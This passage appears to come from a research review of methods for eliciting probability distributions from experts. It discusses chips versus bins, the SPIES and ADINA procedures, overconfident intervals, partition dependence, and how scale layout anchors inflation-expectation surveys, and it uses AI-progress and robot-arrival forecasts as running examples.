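A more serious problem is that the paper gives the correct answer as 77% but describes the sequence as ten ones, ten twos and six images, so ones made up only 38% of the items. Numbers of either kind made up 77%. The students probably judged that share, since both groups averaged over 70%, but the paper doesn't say so. The same doubt affects an earlier experiment in the paper, where students who received instructions about the betting method averaged 30% and students without instructions averaged 42%. The researchers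 take the correct answer to be 23%, the share of images, and conclude that instructions help. If the correct answer was 38%, the students without instructions were closer. This paper should carry little weight in choosing between formats until someone resolves the discrepancy.

### What doctors preferred

In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore and colleagues asked urologists and oncologists to estimate a figure that an economic model of a prostate cancer treatment needed but the medical literature didn't provide. The figure was the proportion of patients who become paralysed, among those whose spinal cord is compressed because of a surge in testosterone at the start of treatment. The researchers invited 27 specialists and interviewed seven, six of whom finished the task.

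Each doctor used both a histogram made of 20 crosses and a hybrid method, in random order. In the hybrid method, the doctor gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, the computer divided the range into four intervals, and the doctor assigned a probability to each. Nobody knew the true figure, so the study couldn't show which method was more accurate.

The comparison shows that the format can change an expert's recorded belief without the expert objecting. The combined distribution had a mean of 10% with the histogram and 14% with the hybrid method, and it was slightly narrower with the histogram. Yet all six doctors accepted the fitted curves from both methods as accurate records of their beliefs.

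The format also affected which doctors seemed most reliable. The researchers asked one seed question and gave more weight to doctors whose answers were closer to published evidence. With the histogram, two doctors received over 90% of the weight, even though they gave opposite answers to the main question. With the hybrid method, the weight was spread more evenly. The weighted means were 9% for the histogram and 19% for the hybrid method, so the choice of format roughly doubled the estimate. The difference might shrink with more seed questions, however. (The choice didn't affect the decision in this case. The treatment cost over £160,000 per year of healthy life with either method, far above the UK's usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000.)

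The doctors found the histogram easier to use than the hybrid method but thought it recorded their beliefs less faithfully. On a scale from 1 to 5, the six who finished gave the histogram a median of 4 for ease of use and the hybrid method 3.5. For faithfulness to their beliefs, the medians were 4 and 4.5. The seventh doctor abandoned the histogram, protesting that "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" Five of the seven would choose the hybrid method in future, and one thought it might be more accurate because it demanded more thought.

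The York students had the opposite preference. After using both formats, 47 of the 72 said they would choose chips next time and 23 preferred bisection, even though chips had at best a small advantage in accuracy. More students also called chips easy (31, compared with 17 for bisection). Neither group's preference shows that the preferred format produces better distributions, so analysts shouldn't report preferences as evidence of accuracy. They are still a reason to offer experts a choice, because a busy expert who dislikes the format may rush the task or give up.

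### From known frequencies to forecasts

Analysts have already applied the results from online participants to experts. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* cites Goldstein and Rothschild, among others, to support the claim that placing chips improves accuracy. It is reasonable to guess that this holds for experts too, but Goldstein and Rothschild's participants had just seen a sample from an existing distribution. An expert asked when AI systems will handle tasks that take a person a month instead has to weigh a trend against reasons why it might change.

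Two of the research teams asked for predictions with a single correct answer. In Study 7, Hu and Simmons gave 1,564 people four prediction questions, about a weight, an age, a temperature and a walking time, and measured how far from the correct bin people put their probability. When the appropriate shape was symmetric, the average distance was about 1.04 bins with the Distribution Builder and 1.13 with sliders, so markers also had an advantage on these questions, but it was less than a tenth of a bin. When the appropriate shape had a long right tail, there was no significant difference.

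Crosetto and De Haan asked participants to forecast the highest temperature in New York City on 4 July 2022, two weeks ahead, without paying them for accuracy. The high was 85°F. People using Click-and-Drag gave 5.7% of their probability to the correct two-degree bin, and people using the other tools gave it between 4.5% and 4.9%. Spreading probability evenly over all 31 bins would have given it 3.2%. Click-and-Drag also had the best average score under two proper scoring rules. Slider users had the most accurate average forecast, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

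Everyone forecast the temperature for the same day, so the result could have been different on a hotter day. There is firmer evidence that the tools affected how much effort people made. Among people using sliders, 8.5% put all their probability in one bin, and 6.7% of those using text boxes did the same, but nobody using Click-and-Drag did. Few of the people who did this can have been certain of the temperature to within two degrees two weeks ahead, so they probably just filled in one bin and moved on.

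To find out which format suits forecasts about technology, researchers could randomly assign knowledgeable forecasters to use quantiles, chips or a drawn curve. They could ask a few hundred questions about benchmark scores, prices and product releases whose answers will be known within a year or two, and score the forecasts with the CRPS. The forecasters would need enough time and training to use each format properly, since the differences in the online studies came partly from rushed or confused participants. This experiment wouldn't test forecasts decades ahead, but it would still require people to turn arguments about the future into probabilities.

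## Whether the format cures intervals that are too narrow

People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), participants' 90% intervals contained it only 30–35% of the time. Second attempts were hardly better than first ones, even among people told to consider the opposite.

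Expertise doesn't correct intervals that are too narrow. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and University of California San Diego students about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. On their own topic, people centred their intervals closer to the truth but also made them narrower, so the intervals contained the truth about as often as on the other topic.

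An analyst could widen everyone's intervals afterwards, but rarely knows how much widening a given expert and question need. If errors follow a bell curve, a "90%" interval that contains the truth half the time needs to be 2.4 times as wide, and one that contains it 30% of the time needs to be 4.3 times as wide. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently, but thinks some psychological manipulations might help a lot. He was giving a general impression of the research, not a review of it. Of these manipulations, researchers have had the most hope for changing the format of the question.

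### Why the intervals come out narrow

One explanation is that people look harder for evidence that supports their first answer than for evidence against it. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, trace this explanation to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Participants in that experiment chose between two answers and said how sure they were, and those who first had to consider evidence against their choice were less confident. But none of the participants gave intervals, and the 2024 result suggests that advising people to consider such evidence does little to widen an interval.

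Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, suggest instead that people reason without bias from too few examples. Someone estimating the population of Burma recalls a few other Asian countries and treats the spread of their populations as the spread of possible answers. Suppose they recall three countries at random and give the range from the smallest to the largest as a 100% interval. Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so half the time it will be the smallest or the largest and fall outside the range. Hansson and colleagues got the same figure when they simulated the process with data on 188 countries. Even someone who recalled seven countries would miss a quarter of the time. *The samplr package* describes software for simulating human judgement that still uses this idea,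 drawing a fixed number of samples and building an interval from them.

People may also narrow their intervals on purpose, because a wide one is of little use to the listener. "Between 1 million and 500 million" is a safe answer about Burma, but it sounds like a refusal to answer. Most experiments give participants no financial reason to avoid this, as a comment on the blog post *the case for overconfidence is overstated* points out. If this explanation is right, people don't fully believe their own intervals. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen that fits it well. Participants gave intervals at a confidence level such as 90%, then estimated that the same intervals would contain the truth much less often, for instance 50% of the time. The small-sample explanation also fits this result, because people who return to an interval may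 remember new examples outside it.

### Separate bounds and ready-made intervals

Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for the two ends of an interval separately. To get an 80% interval, they asked for a number that the true value had a 90% chance of exceeding, and then for a number that it had a 90% chance of falling below. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), they suggested that answering two questions makes people draw on more evidence. Haran and colleagues call the improvement modest. In a comparison of this kind reported in a blog post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% when they gave each end separately. That closes nearly half of the gap, but the intervals still miss the truth 43% of the time instead of 20%. A facilitator who asks for the 5% and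 95% quantiles in separate questions is already using this method.

Overconfidence falls further when people judge how likely a given interval is to contain the true value, instead of producing an interval themselves. Winman, Hansson and Juslin report in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that this almost abolished overconfidence about the same intervals. The small-sample theory predicts this result. Suppose one person gives the range of three remembered countries as a 100% interval, and a second person judges it by recalling three other countries. On average, about half of those will fall inside the interval, so the second person will say roughly 50%, which is how often such an interval contains the true value.

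In their 2003 experiment, Hansson and colleagues had 20 people produce 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of countries, and another 20 people judge the probability that those intervals contained the true population. The judges were much less overconfident, though their probabilities were still about 10 percentage points too high. When the judges then produced their own intervals, they were about as overconfident as the people who had never judged any.

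Winman and colleagues turned this into a procedure called ADINA (adaptive interval assessment). The analyst chooses a target probability and offers an interval, and the expert says how likely it is to contain the truth. The analyst then widens the interval if the answer is below the target, or narrows it if the answer is above. For example, an analyst with a target of 90% might ask how likely it is that AI time horizons will reach one working month between 6 and 18 months from now. The expert invented at the start would say about 60%. The same expert would give a range of 5 to 30 months about 85% and a range of 4 to 32 months about 90%, and the analyst would stop there. According to Haran and colleagues, the method reduced overprecision, but people went back to narrow intervals when they returned to the usual format.

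In a simpler version, experts judge intervals they set themselves. *How To Survey Confidence* cites a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the interval contained the truth. Their 80% intervals contained it 68% of the time. The researchers considered this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but a comparison between studies is weaker evidence than one within a single experiment.

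### SPIES: a probability for every bin

Haran and colleagues developed Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), in which the respondent sees bins that cover every possible value and types a probability for each, making sure they add up to 100%. Haran and colleagues expected this format to reduce overprecision by making people consider extreme values that might not otherwise occur to them.

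The analyst computes the interval from the probabilities the respondent gives to each bin, since the respondent never states an interval. Suppose someone forecasting a temperature gives 5% to the 50s Fahrenheit, 20% to the 60s, 40% to the 70s, 25% to the 80s and 10% to the 90s. The analyst starts with the most likely bin, the 70s, and adds the more likely of its two neighbours, the 80s, which brings the total to 65%. Adding the 60s brings it to 85%. Adding all of the 90s would bring it to 95%, so the analyst adds only half of that bin. The 90% interval therefore runs from 60°F to about 95°F.

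In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Each person gave a 90% interval, the 5% and 95% quantiles, and probabilities for nine bins, in random order. The intervals computed from the bins contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for both the direct intervals and those formed by the quantiles.

Greater width explains why the bins did better than the direct intervals, since the average widths were 32°F and 24°F. It doesn't explain why they did better than the quantiles, which were 33°F apart on average. The difference is that the widths of the quantile intervals varied almost twice as much. Eight of them reached below 30°F or above 119°F, and such intervals raise the average width without compensating for other people's narrow ones. With bins, nobody's interval could extend that far. (The quantile result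 is also a warning about asking for separate bounds, which here produced wider intervals but no more hits.)

The 88% hit rate is close to what perfect calibration would produce, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because everyone was forecasting almost the same thing. The actual highs were all between 67°F and 73°F, close to the middle of a scale whose end bins were "below 40°F" and "110°F or above". Someone who knew nothing about Pittsburgh and spread probability evenly over the bins would have produced a very wide interval with the true value near its centre. An unusual cold spell could have made the hit rate much lower.

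The second experiment tested whether the result depended on the choice of bins. Haran and colleagues asked 116 people online to forecast the high temperature in Washington, DC, one month ahead. Most used bins that covered a range of 100 or 200 degrees, divided into 10 or 20 parts, with an extra bin at each end for more extreme values. The other 24 people gave a direct 90% interval, and seven of those intervals contained the true temperature, a hit rate of 29%. The hit rate with bins was 74%, and each of the four layouts had a higher hit rate than the direct intervals.

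Finer bins produced narrower intervals. People with 20 bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people with 10. Over the same range, the finer bins were half as wide, so people would have had to use twice as many to cover as many degrees, but they used only about 50% more. The size of the range didn't seem to matter in itself. When the bins were 10 degrees wide, the intervals averaged 33°F to 34°F in width whether the range was 100 or 200 degrees. An analyst can therefore change an expert's recorded uncertainty by changing the width of the bins.

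In the third experiment, 334 people estimated when 16 American presidents had first won election. They gave direct 90% intervals for eight presidents and used ten bins, one for each decade of the twentieth century, for the other eight. The hit rate was 77% with bins and 54% with direct intervals. The intervals from the bins were also twice as wide (36 years compared with 18). The bins themselves caused part of this difference in width, because a person who knew that John F. Kennedy won in 1960 could give a one-year interval directly, but with bins had to assign all of the probability to the 1960s.

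In all three experiments, the midpoints of the intervals were no closer to the truth with bins than with direct intervals, so the hit rate rose because the intervals covered more of the scale. Hit rates of 74% and 77% are also well below 90%.

Haran and colleagues also reported a carry-over effect. People who started with bins later gave direct intervals averaging 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for people who started with direct intervals. ADINA had not produced such an effect. The result suggested that a facilitator could use bins to train experts.

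### A wider record and a less confident person

These hit rates support the claim that bins produce wider recorded distributions. They do not show that filling in bins makes people less confident, since someone could be just as sure as before and still put a few per cent in distant bins because the form seemed to require it.

Hu and Simmons raised this objection in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023) and ran ten preregistered studies designed to avoid it. Participants predicted the results of sports games or the preferences of other survey respondents. Some then spread probability over a full set of bins, while others gave a 90% interval or did neither. Finally, everyone answered the same questions about their best guess, rating their confidence from 1 to 9 and estimating how likely the guess was to be correct or nearly correct. Building a distribution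 usually raised confidence, although Hu and Simmons had expected to confirm that it lowers confidence.

The table compares people who built a distribution with people who gave only a best guess. In each study, "close" meant within a stated distance of the truth, such as five points in a basketball score.

| Study and topic | Stated chance of being close: guess only | Stated chance: with distribution | Actually close: guess only | Actually close: with distribution |
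|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, American football | 59% | 63% | 39% | 36% |
| 3, preferences (guess made first) | 47% | 51% | 23% | 23% |
| 4, preferences | 51% | 51% | 17% | 17% |
| 6, American football | 49% | 51% | 25% | 27% |
| 9, basketball | 57% | 62% | 33% | 35% |
| 10, basketball | 56% | 61% | 42% | 42% |

Participants were already far too confident, and building a distribution raised their confidence by up to about five percentage points. Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance, but the direction was consistent. Hu and Simmons made 46 comparisons, one for each prediction question, and the few in which the distribution seemed to lower confidence all came from Study 4. In Study 2, people could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess. Those who had built a distribution were slightly more willing to bet, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

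Study 1 shows most clearly that a format can widen intervals without making people less confident in their predictions. Participants predicted the winners of four football games and then gave either a 90% interval for the winning margin or a full distribution over bins. Hu and Simmons report in their supplementary material that the distributions implied 90% intervals about 39 points wide, while the directly stated intervals averaged 19 points. By Haran and colleagues' measure, the people who gave distributions were far less overconfident. But they gave their chosen team a 68% chance of winning, almost the same as the 69% given by those who stated intervals.

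Bins didn't always produce wider intervals, either. In Study 6, the intervals from bins were about 19 points wide, compared with about 23 for the direct ones. Hu and Simmons think this may be because their calculation limited the distributions to scores between 0 and 40.

Studies 9 and 10 provide some evidence that people give probability to bins they don't think could contain the answer. One group first ticked the ranges that might contain the answer and then built a distribution. Over 60% of them gave some probability to a range they hadn't ticked. This fits the objection, but some of them may have left a range unticked because they thought it had only a 2% chance, then recorded the 2% when the form asked for a number.

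### How spreading probability can raise confidence

Hu and Simmons think people become more confident when they see their own distribution. In Study 9, the bin that contained a person's best guess and the two bins beside it received 83% of the probability on average. Someone who has just built such a peak may take it as a sign that the guess was good. In follow-up surveys, most people who had become more confident explained that the task had made their guess seem more likely or the alternatives less plausible. Many of those who had become less confident said they had noticed possibilities they hadn't considered, which is the effect Haran and colleagues had hoped for.

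Other results in the series fit this account. People who only ticked the possible ranges were no more confident than people who just gave a guess, but those who also assigned probabilities to the ranges were more confident. The difference was clear in Study 9 and a little less clear in Study 10. This suggests that assigning probabilities affects confidence more than looking at the whole range does. Giving a second-best and a third-best guess also tended to raise people's confidence in their first guess.

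Hu and Simmons also tested the carry-over effect. They worried that Haran and colleagues' participants might have lost confidence as they worked through 16 presidents, which would make later intervals wider whatever came before. Haran and colleagues had checked that intervals didn't widen within each set of eight, but Hu and Simmons considered this inconclusive. They had 1,915 people make best guesses about other participants' preferences and habits. Half of them built a distribution, and then everyone gave a 90% interval for the same question. The people who had built distributions didn't give wider intervals than the others.

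The new study wasn't an exact repeat, because the original participants had practised with bins on eight presidents before giving intervals for different ones. More practice might help. But the new study was much larger, and Hansson and colleagues had also found that people went back to giving narrow intervals after judging ready-made ones. A facilitator shouldn't assume that filling in a row of bins will improve the intervals an expert gives afterwards.

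The finding that distributions raise confidence also has limits. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the effect tended to shrink as they answered more questions. They filled in the bins with sliders, which Hu and Simmons later found to be generally less accurate than stacking markers, so the result may not apply to chips. The questions were also mainly about values close to the best guess, whereas a 90% interval depends on the tails. A person could become surer that the guess is nearly right and also give more probability to values far from it.

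### Doubt that never reaches the distribution

Distributions can also be too narrow when people use bins. Soll and colleagues, including SPIES co-inventor Don Moore, collected distributions with a version of that method. In their first experiment, 594 people had to pass a quiz on the method and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The probabilities they gave to the bins they thought most likely were still about 10 percentage points too high on average.

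Soll and colleagues' third experiment suggests why. They divided facts about American cities, such as commuting times, into five categories. They asked some people what share of workers fell in the most common category, whichever that was. Across six topics, the average answer was 42%, and the truth was 41%. Other people had to pick the category they thought was most common and give the chance that a randomly chosen worker was in it. Their answers should have been lower, because they might have picked the wrong category. Instead, their answers averaged 41%, but only 28% of cases fell in the categories they had picked. People knew roughly how concentrated the real distribution was, but on average they answered as if they were certain to have picked the most common category.

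Soll and colleagues found that people who felt unsure of their choice gave lower probabilities, but people who felt sure raised theirs, and the two adjustments cancelled out. Confidence in the choice could at most have justified leaving the probabilities unchanged.

This also helps explain an apparently contradictory result. In *Wide of the mark* (2015), Moore, Carter and Yang asked people about chance events with known probabilities and found that the distributions people gave were too wide. Soll and colleagues point out that a distribution can be wider than the real one and still too narrow for someone who doesn't know exactly where the real one lies.

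An expert forecasting AI progress could make the same mistake by describing the uncertainty within one view of the future and forgetting that the view might be wrong. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that time horizons will reach one working month in 8 to 12 months if the current trend holds, but sees a 40% chance that it won't hold, in which case the date will fall outside that range. The expert's probability for 8 to 12 months is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If the expert reports that range as a 90% interval, it will be much too narrow, even though the expert knew the trend might not hold. Adding more bins won't necessarily fix this. As with the possible ban on house-wiring robots, the facilitator should ask about the two cases separately and combine the answers.

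Feedback can also improve calibration. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004) reports that forecasters were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback. They seem to have learned how much noise the series contained, and did not improve simply by giving extremely wide intervals. Feedback on a forecast for 2040 would come too late to use, but an AI researcher could practise by forecasting benchmark scores due within a few months.

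## Anchors in the scale, the bins and the order of questions

Haran and colleagues could make people appear more or less certain about the weather by changing only the width of the bins. Before the expert answers, the analyst has to choose the bin width, the order of the questions, the ends of the axis and the starting position of any slider. Each choice shows the expert a number or a layout that implies one. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, attributes anchoring to people starting from an initial value and not adjusting it far enough. No format avoids this problem completely. Even without a chart or bins, the analyst has to ask for something first, and the expert will remember that answer when answering the next question.

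### Middle first or limits first

SHELF's facilitators ask for plausible limits before the median. The case for this order goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, who suggested in 1974 that people who start with a best guess anchor on it and set their limits too close to it. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, describe the later evidence as mixed. Russo and Schoemaker found the predicted effect, but Block and Harper found the opposite, and so did Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson. Block and Harper used printed booklets, so their participants could have answered the questions in any order.

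Welsh and colleagues ran their own test with software that locked each question until the participant had answered the one before. They showed 36 students arrays of 100 to 300 circles and asked how many there were. When the students gave only a minimum and a maximum, their ranges were 100 circles wide on average. When they gave a best guess first, the ranges were 85 wide. Tversky and Kahneman predicted a difference in this direction, but the widths varied so much that it could easily be chance, or a real effect that 36 students were too few to confirm.

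The order made little practical difference. The students' ranges contained the true number 24% of the time with the best guess first and 27% without it, while their average confidence was 73% and 76%. They were overconfident by almost 50 percentage points either way.

The same students tried a version that pushed them towards wider ranges. After they gave a range, the program showed them a lower minimum and a higher maximum, supposedly from earlier participants, and let them revise. The final ranges were only about five circles wider than those from the simple version. The MOLE method, which never asked for a range, helped more. The program repeatedly showed two random numbers between 0 and 400, and the student chose the one they thought was closer to the true number and said how sure they were. After ten choices, the values a student hadn't ruled out included the truth 91% of the time. But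 the analyst had supplied a scale with every true value in its middle half, which made the truth harder to miss. An analyst asking about a technology that may be 5 or 50 years away can't position the scale so well.

There is no strong evidence that asking for limits first prevents narrow distributions, but it is still a sensible order if the facilitator watches for the new anchor that the limits create. The robotics expert gave limits of 1 and 40 years. The middle of an ordinary axis between those limits is 20.5 years, while the middle of a logarithmic axis is 6.3 years, much closer to the expert's median of 5. An expert who picks the median by pointing at a chart may well give a later answer on the ordinary axis. The facilitator can avoid this by asking for the median in words before showing any chart.

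Earlier answers can also become anchors in a series of probability questions. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied surveys that experts completed online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. Their model treats each answer as a mixture of the expert's own probability, a pull towards equal shares and a pull towards two previous answers. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same screen, and some anchoring remained even when the questionnaire was carefully designed. A survey designer can vary the order, so that some experts start with the chance of an event within two years and others with the chance within fifteen. The pulls from earlier answers should then partly cancel out in the group's average, but they will remain in each expert's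 answers.

### Pulled towards equal shares

The bins themselves are an anchor. People tend to give an outcome more probability when the analyst splits it into more bins, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed outcome the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. With five bins, each would start at 20%.

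Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe two of the experiments behind this idea. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study and practise these methods for a living, forecast how many members the society would have in five years. Half saw four bins up to 1,000 and one above it, while the others saw one bin up to 1,000 and four above it. In the other experiment, business students forecast where two stock indices would end the year, using different bins for each index. The last digit of each student's phone number determined which index went with which bins.

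| Outcome | Median probability when it was one bin | Median probability when it was split |
|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members | 12% (one bin of five) | 27% (four bins of five) |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (one bin of four) | 50% (three bins of four) |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (one bin of four) | 75% (three bins of four) |

The students typically rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7 out of 10 and of the Jakarta index at 0. For Jakarta, the median answers were exactly what you would get by giving every bin the same probability. Knowledge reduced the effect but didn't remove it, even among specialists in decision analysis. This is a problem for forecasts of distant technologies, where experts may know a lot about the field but have little basis for thinking one decade more likely than another.

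An older explanation from psychology for results like these is that people forget possibilities that aren't in front of them. This was the usual interpretation of a 1978 study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. When some causes were removed from the list, people gave too little of the missing probability to "all other causes". Fox and Clemen tested the explanation by asking about the next top-ranked American business school. Naming the obvious candidates inside a single option ("Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton") didn't increase its probability, but asking about each candidate separately did. Forgetting can't explain that difference, since people saw the same names both times. An analyst can therefore remind experts of a possibility by mentioning it in a bin's label, without giving it a bin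 of its own.

A question can imply a set of bins without showing any. Fox and Rottenstreich asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording suggests two outcomes (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support in the study where people chose whether to take a bet.

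Fixed-value questions therefore have an anchor too. "What is the chance that the robot arrives within two years?" divides the future into yes and no, which may pull the answer towards 50%. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people also show partition dependence when they give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

### The same belief in four bins or six

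A simple formula shows how much the bins could matter. Suppose the expert's true probability for bin $i$ is $b_i$, there are $n$ bins, and the expert's answer is a weighted average of the true probability and an equal share:

$$p_i = (1-w)\,b_i + \frac{w}{n}$$

The weight $w$ is 0 for someone whom the bins don't affect and 1 for someone who gives every bin the same probability. The experiments above give a rough estimate of $w$. For the Decision Analysis Society, changing the bins raised the equal-share answer by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%, and the median answer by 15 points, which implies a weight of about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta.

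We now give the robotics expert the specialists' weight of 0.25 and assume that the expert's belief is the lognormal with a median of 5 years. The analyst could use four bins, or split either the first or the last of them into three to make six.

| Years until the robot arrives | Belief | Four bins | Six bins, "under 4" split | Six bins, "over 16" split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 39% | 35% | 42% | 33% |
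| 4–8 | 34% | 32% | 29% | 29% |
| 8–16 | 21% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Over 16 | 7% | 11% | 9% | 18% |

The beliefs add up to 101% because of rounding. The recorded chance of waiting more than 16 years is twice as high in the last column as in the one before it. If the analyst spreads each bin's probability evenly, the median is 5.1 years with the early bins split and 6.3 years with the late bins split. An analyst who splits the bins more finely at the end of the scale that interests them will therefore tend to elicit more probability there.

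One remedy is to choose bins that the expert considers about equally likely, so that a pull towards equal shares does no harm. But the analyst first has to find out where the boundaries of those bins are. If they come from the expert's own quartiles, the pull may lead the expert to agree that all four bins are equally likely even when one of the quartiles was a mistake. This weakens the consistency check used with quartiles, which is a good reason to use bets as well, or to test the expert with boundaries they didn't suggest.

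### Moving and stretching the scale

Central banks ask households to spread probability over bins for next year's inflation, so the choice of scale affects the figures the banks use to set policy. Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026), in *Measuring inflation expectations*, found that shifting the scale shifted the answers in the same direction, and that stretching it spread them out. According to the 2023 working paper, they began with the New York Fed's scale, which has ten bins centred on zero, including an open bin at each end for changes of more than 12%. In December 2021, when prices had risen about 7% in a year, they gave some 1,300 Americans either this scale or one of twelve variations.

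| Scale | Average forecast | Average standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.6% | 3.1 |
| Moved down by 12 points | −0.3% | 3.8 |
| Moved up by 12 points | 8.2% | 3.5 |
| Half as wide | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| Twice as wide | 6.2% | 6.1 |

The average of −0.3% should be read with some caution because it depends on how far the analyst assumes the top bin extends. When the researchers moved the scale down by 12 points, everyone who expected prices to rise had to use a single open bin, "0% or more". The probability that people gave to falling prices doesn't depend on this assumption. It was 36% with the lowered scale, 9% with the original and about 3% with the raised one.

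Wider bins made people look more uncertain because people used about six bins on average whatever the width. Someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three bins on the original scale but only one when the bins are four times as wide. Splitting the range from −2% to 2% into more bins also raised its share of the probability, from 13% on the original scale to 20% on the version with the most bins near zero. The original scale already has narrower bins near zero than further out, which may make the public seem more confident of low inflation than it is.

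Germany's central bank tested two of the changes on about 4,000 households in June 2022. The effects were in the same directions and proportionally about as large, so they don't seem to be specific to one online sample. Better-educated or more financially literate Americans also showed little sign of being less affected.

After filling in the bins, the American participants gave a single best guess for inflation, and moving the scale had no significant effect on it. This suggests that the scale mostly changed how people reported their beliefs in the bins, not the beliefs themselves, although with about 100 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect. People's answers also contradicted each other more often when the scale was lowered. With the original scale, 62% of best guesses were compatible with the average implied by the same person's bins, compared with 45% when the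 scale was 12 points lower.

The obvious remedy is to fit the scale to what people currently expect. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2023) found that answers became more consistent when the scale had more detailed bins for high inflation. In *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, Becker, Duersch and colleagues shifted the scale towards households' current expectations in two large randomised experiments. But if a survey's scale changes between years, it is hard to tell how much of any change in the answers comes from the scale. If the last bin in a repeated technology survey starts at 2050 one year and 2040 the next, for example, the forecasts may get earlier even if nobody has changed their mind.

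### Where the slider starts

A slider or a ready-made curve shows an answer before the expert has entered one. A busy expert may leave it unchanged, as many users of the movable curve did in Crosetto and De Haan's copying test. An expert who does move the curve may stop as soon as it looks acceptable, which would leave it too close to its starting position.

An empty screen avoids influencing experts with a starting curve. If the tool needs one, the software can place it at random for each expert and record its position, so that the analyst can compare starting positions with final answers. If experts whose curves started ten years later also finish two years later on average, the starting position shifts their answers by about a fifth of the difference, and the analyst can report that figure with the forecasts. This takes at least a few dozen experts, because with five or six, ordinary disagreement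 would hide the effect.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

Response format has its largest effect on very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

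The surveys differed both in whether they asked for percentages or odds and in whether they gave examples of very unlikely events, so either or both changes may be responsible. With percentages, the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, and someone who means "almost impossible" may write it without intending to say 1 in 100. With odds, 1 in a million is as easy to write as 1 in 100. But the examples were also anchors, because they showed respondents what size of number the asker considered normal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without examples.

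Until someone does that, neither median is a reliable measure of what the public believes. When the institute asked superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and experts for percentages, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Both groups may be more used to small probabilities than the public is, but the public survey can't show how much their answers would change in another format.

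In an interview, the facilitator can translate the answer into coin tosses and ask if the expert still accepts it. A 5% chance is slightly less likely than getting four heads in a row with a fair coin, and 1 in 15 million is about as likely as 24 heads in a row. Many people who gave either answer would probably want to change it after hearing the comparison. The facilitator should use the same comparisons with every expert, because the comparisons can be anchors too.

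### Checks that expose an anchor

The most direct check is to randomise the layout, as Fox and Clemen did. If half of a large group gets extra bins at the early end of the scale and the other half gets them at the late end, the difference between the two groups' answers shows how much the layout affects them. In a group of ten, the experts' disagreements would hide the effect, so each expert has to answer with both layouts. The analyst should leave some time between the two sessions, since the first set of answers can become an anchor for the second.

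Renooij recommends asking for both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. She also describes asking the same question again later. Both checks catch carelessness and misunderstandings, but they can miss an anchor. If the question is repeated with the same bins, the same anchor is present both times. And if a yes-or-no question pulls every answer towards 50%, the two probabilities will still add up to 100%. For example, the robotics expert believes there is a 93% chance that the robot arrives within 16 years and a 7% chance that it takes longer. If the 50% anchor has a weight of 0.25, the expert would answer 82% and 18%.

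Comparing an expert's direct probability for a range with the one found by subtraction does reveal the pull towards 50%. Under the formula, the same expert gives a 67% chance that the robot arrives within 8 years and an 82% chance within 16, which implies 15% for the years in between. Asked directly about those years, the expert says 28%. The pull cancels out in the subtraction but remains in the direct answer, so the gap of 13 percentage points is about half of $w$. Dividing 15% by 0.75 gives 20%, close to the true belief of 21%.

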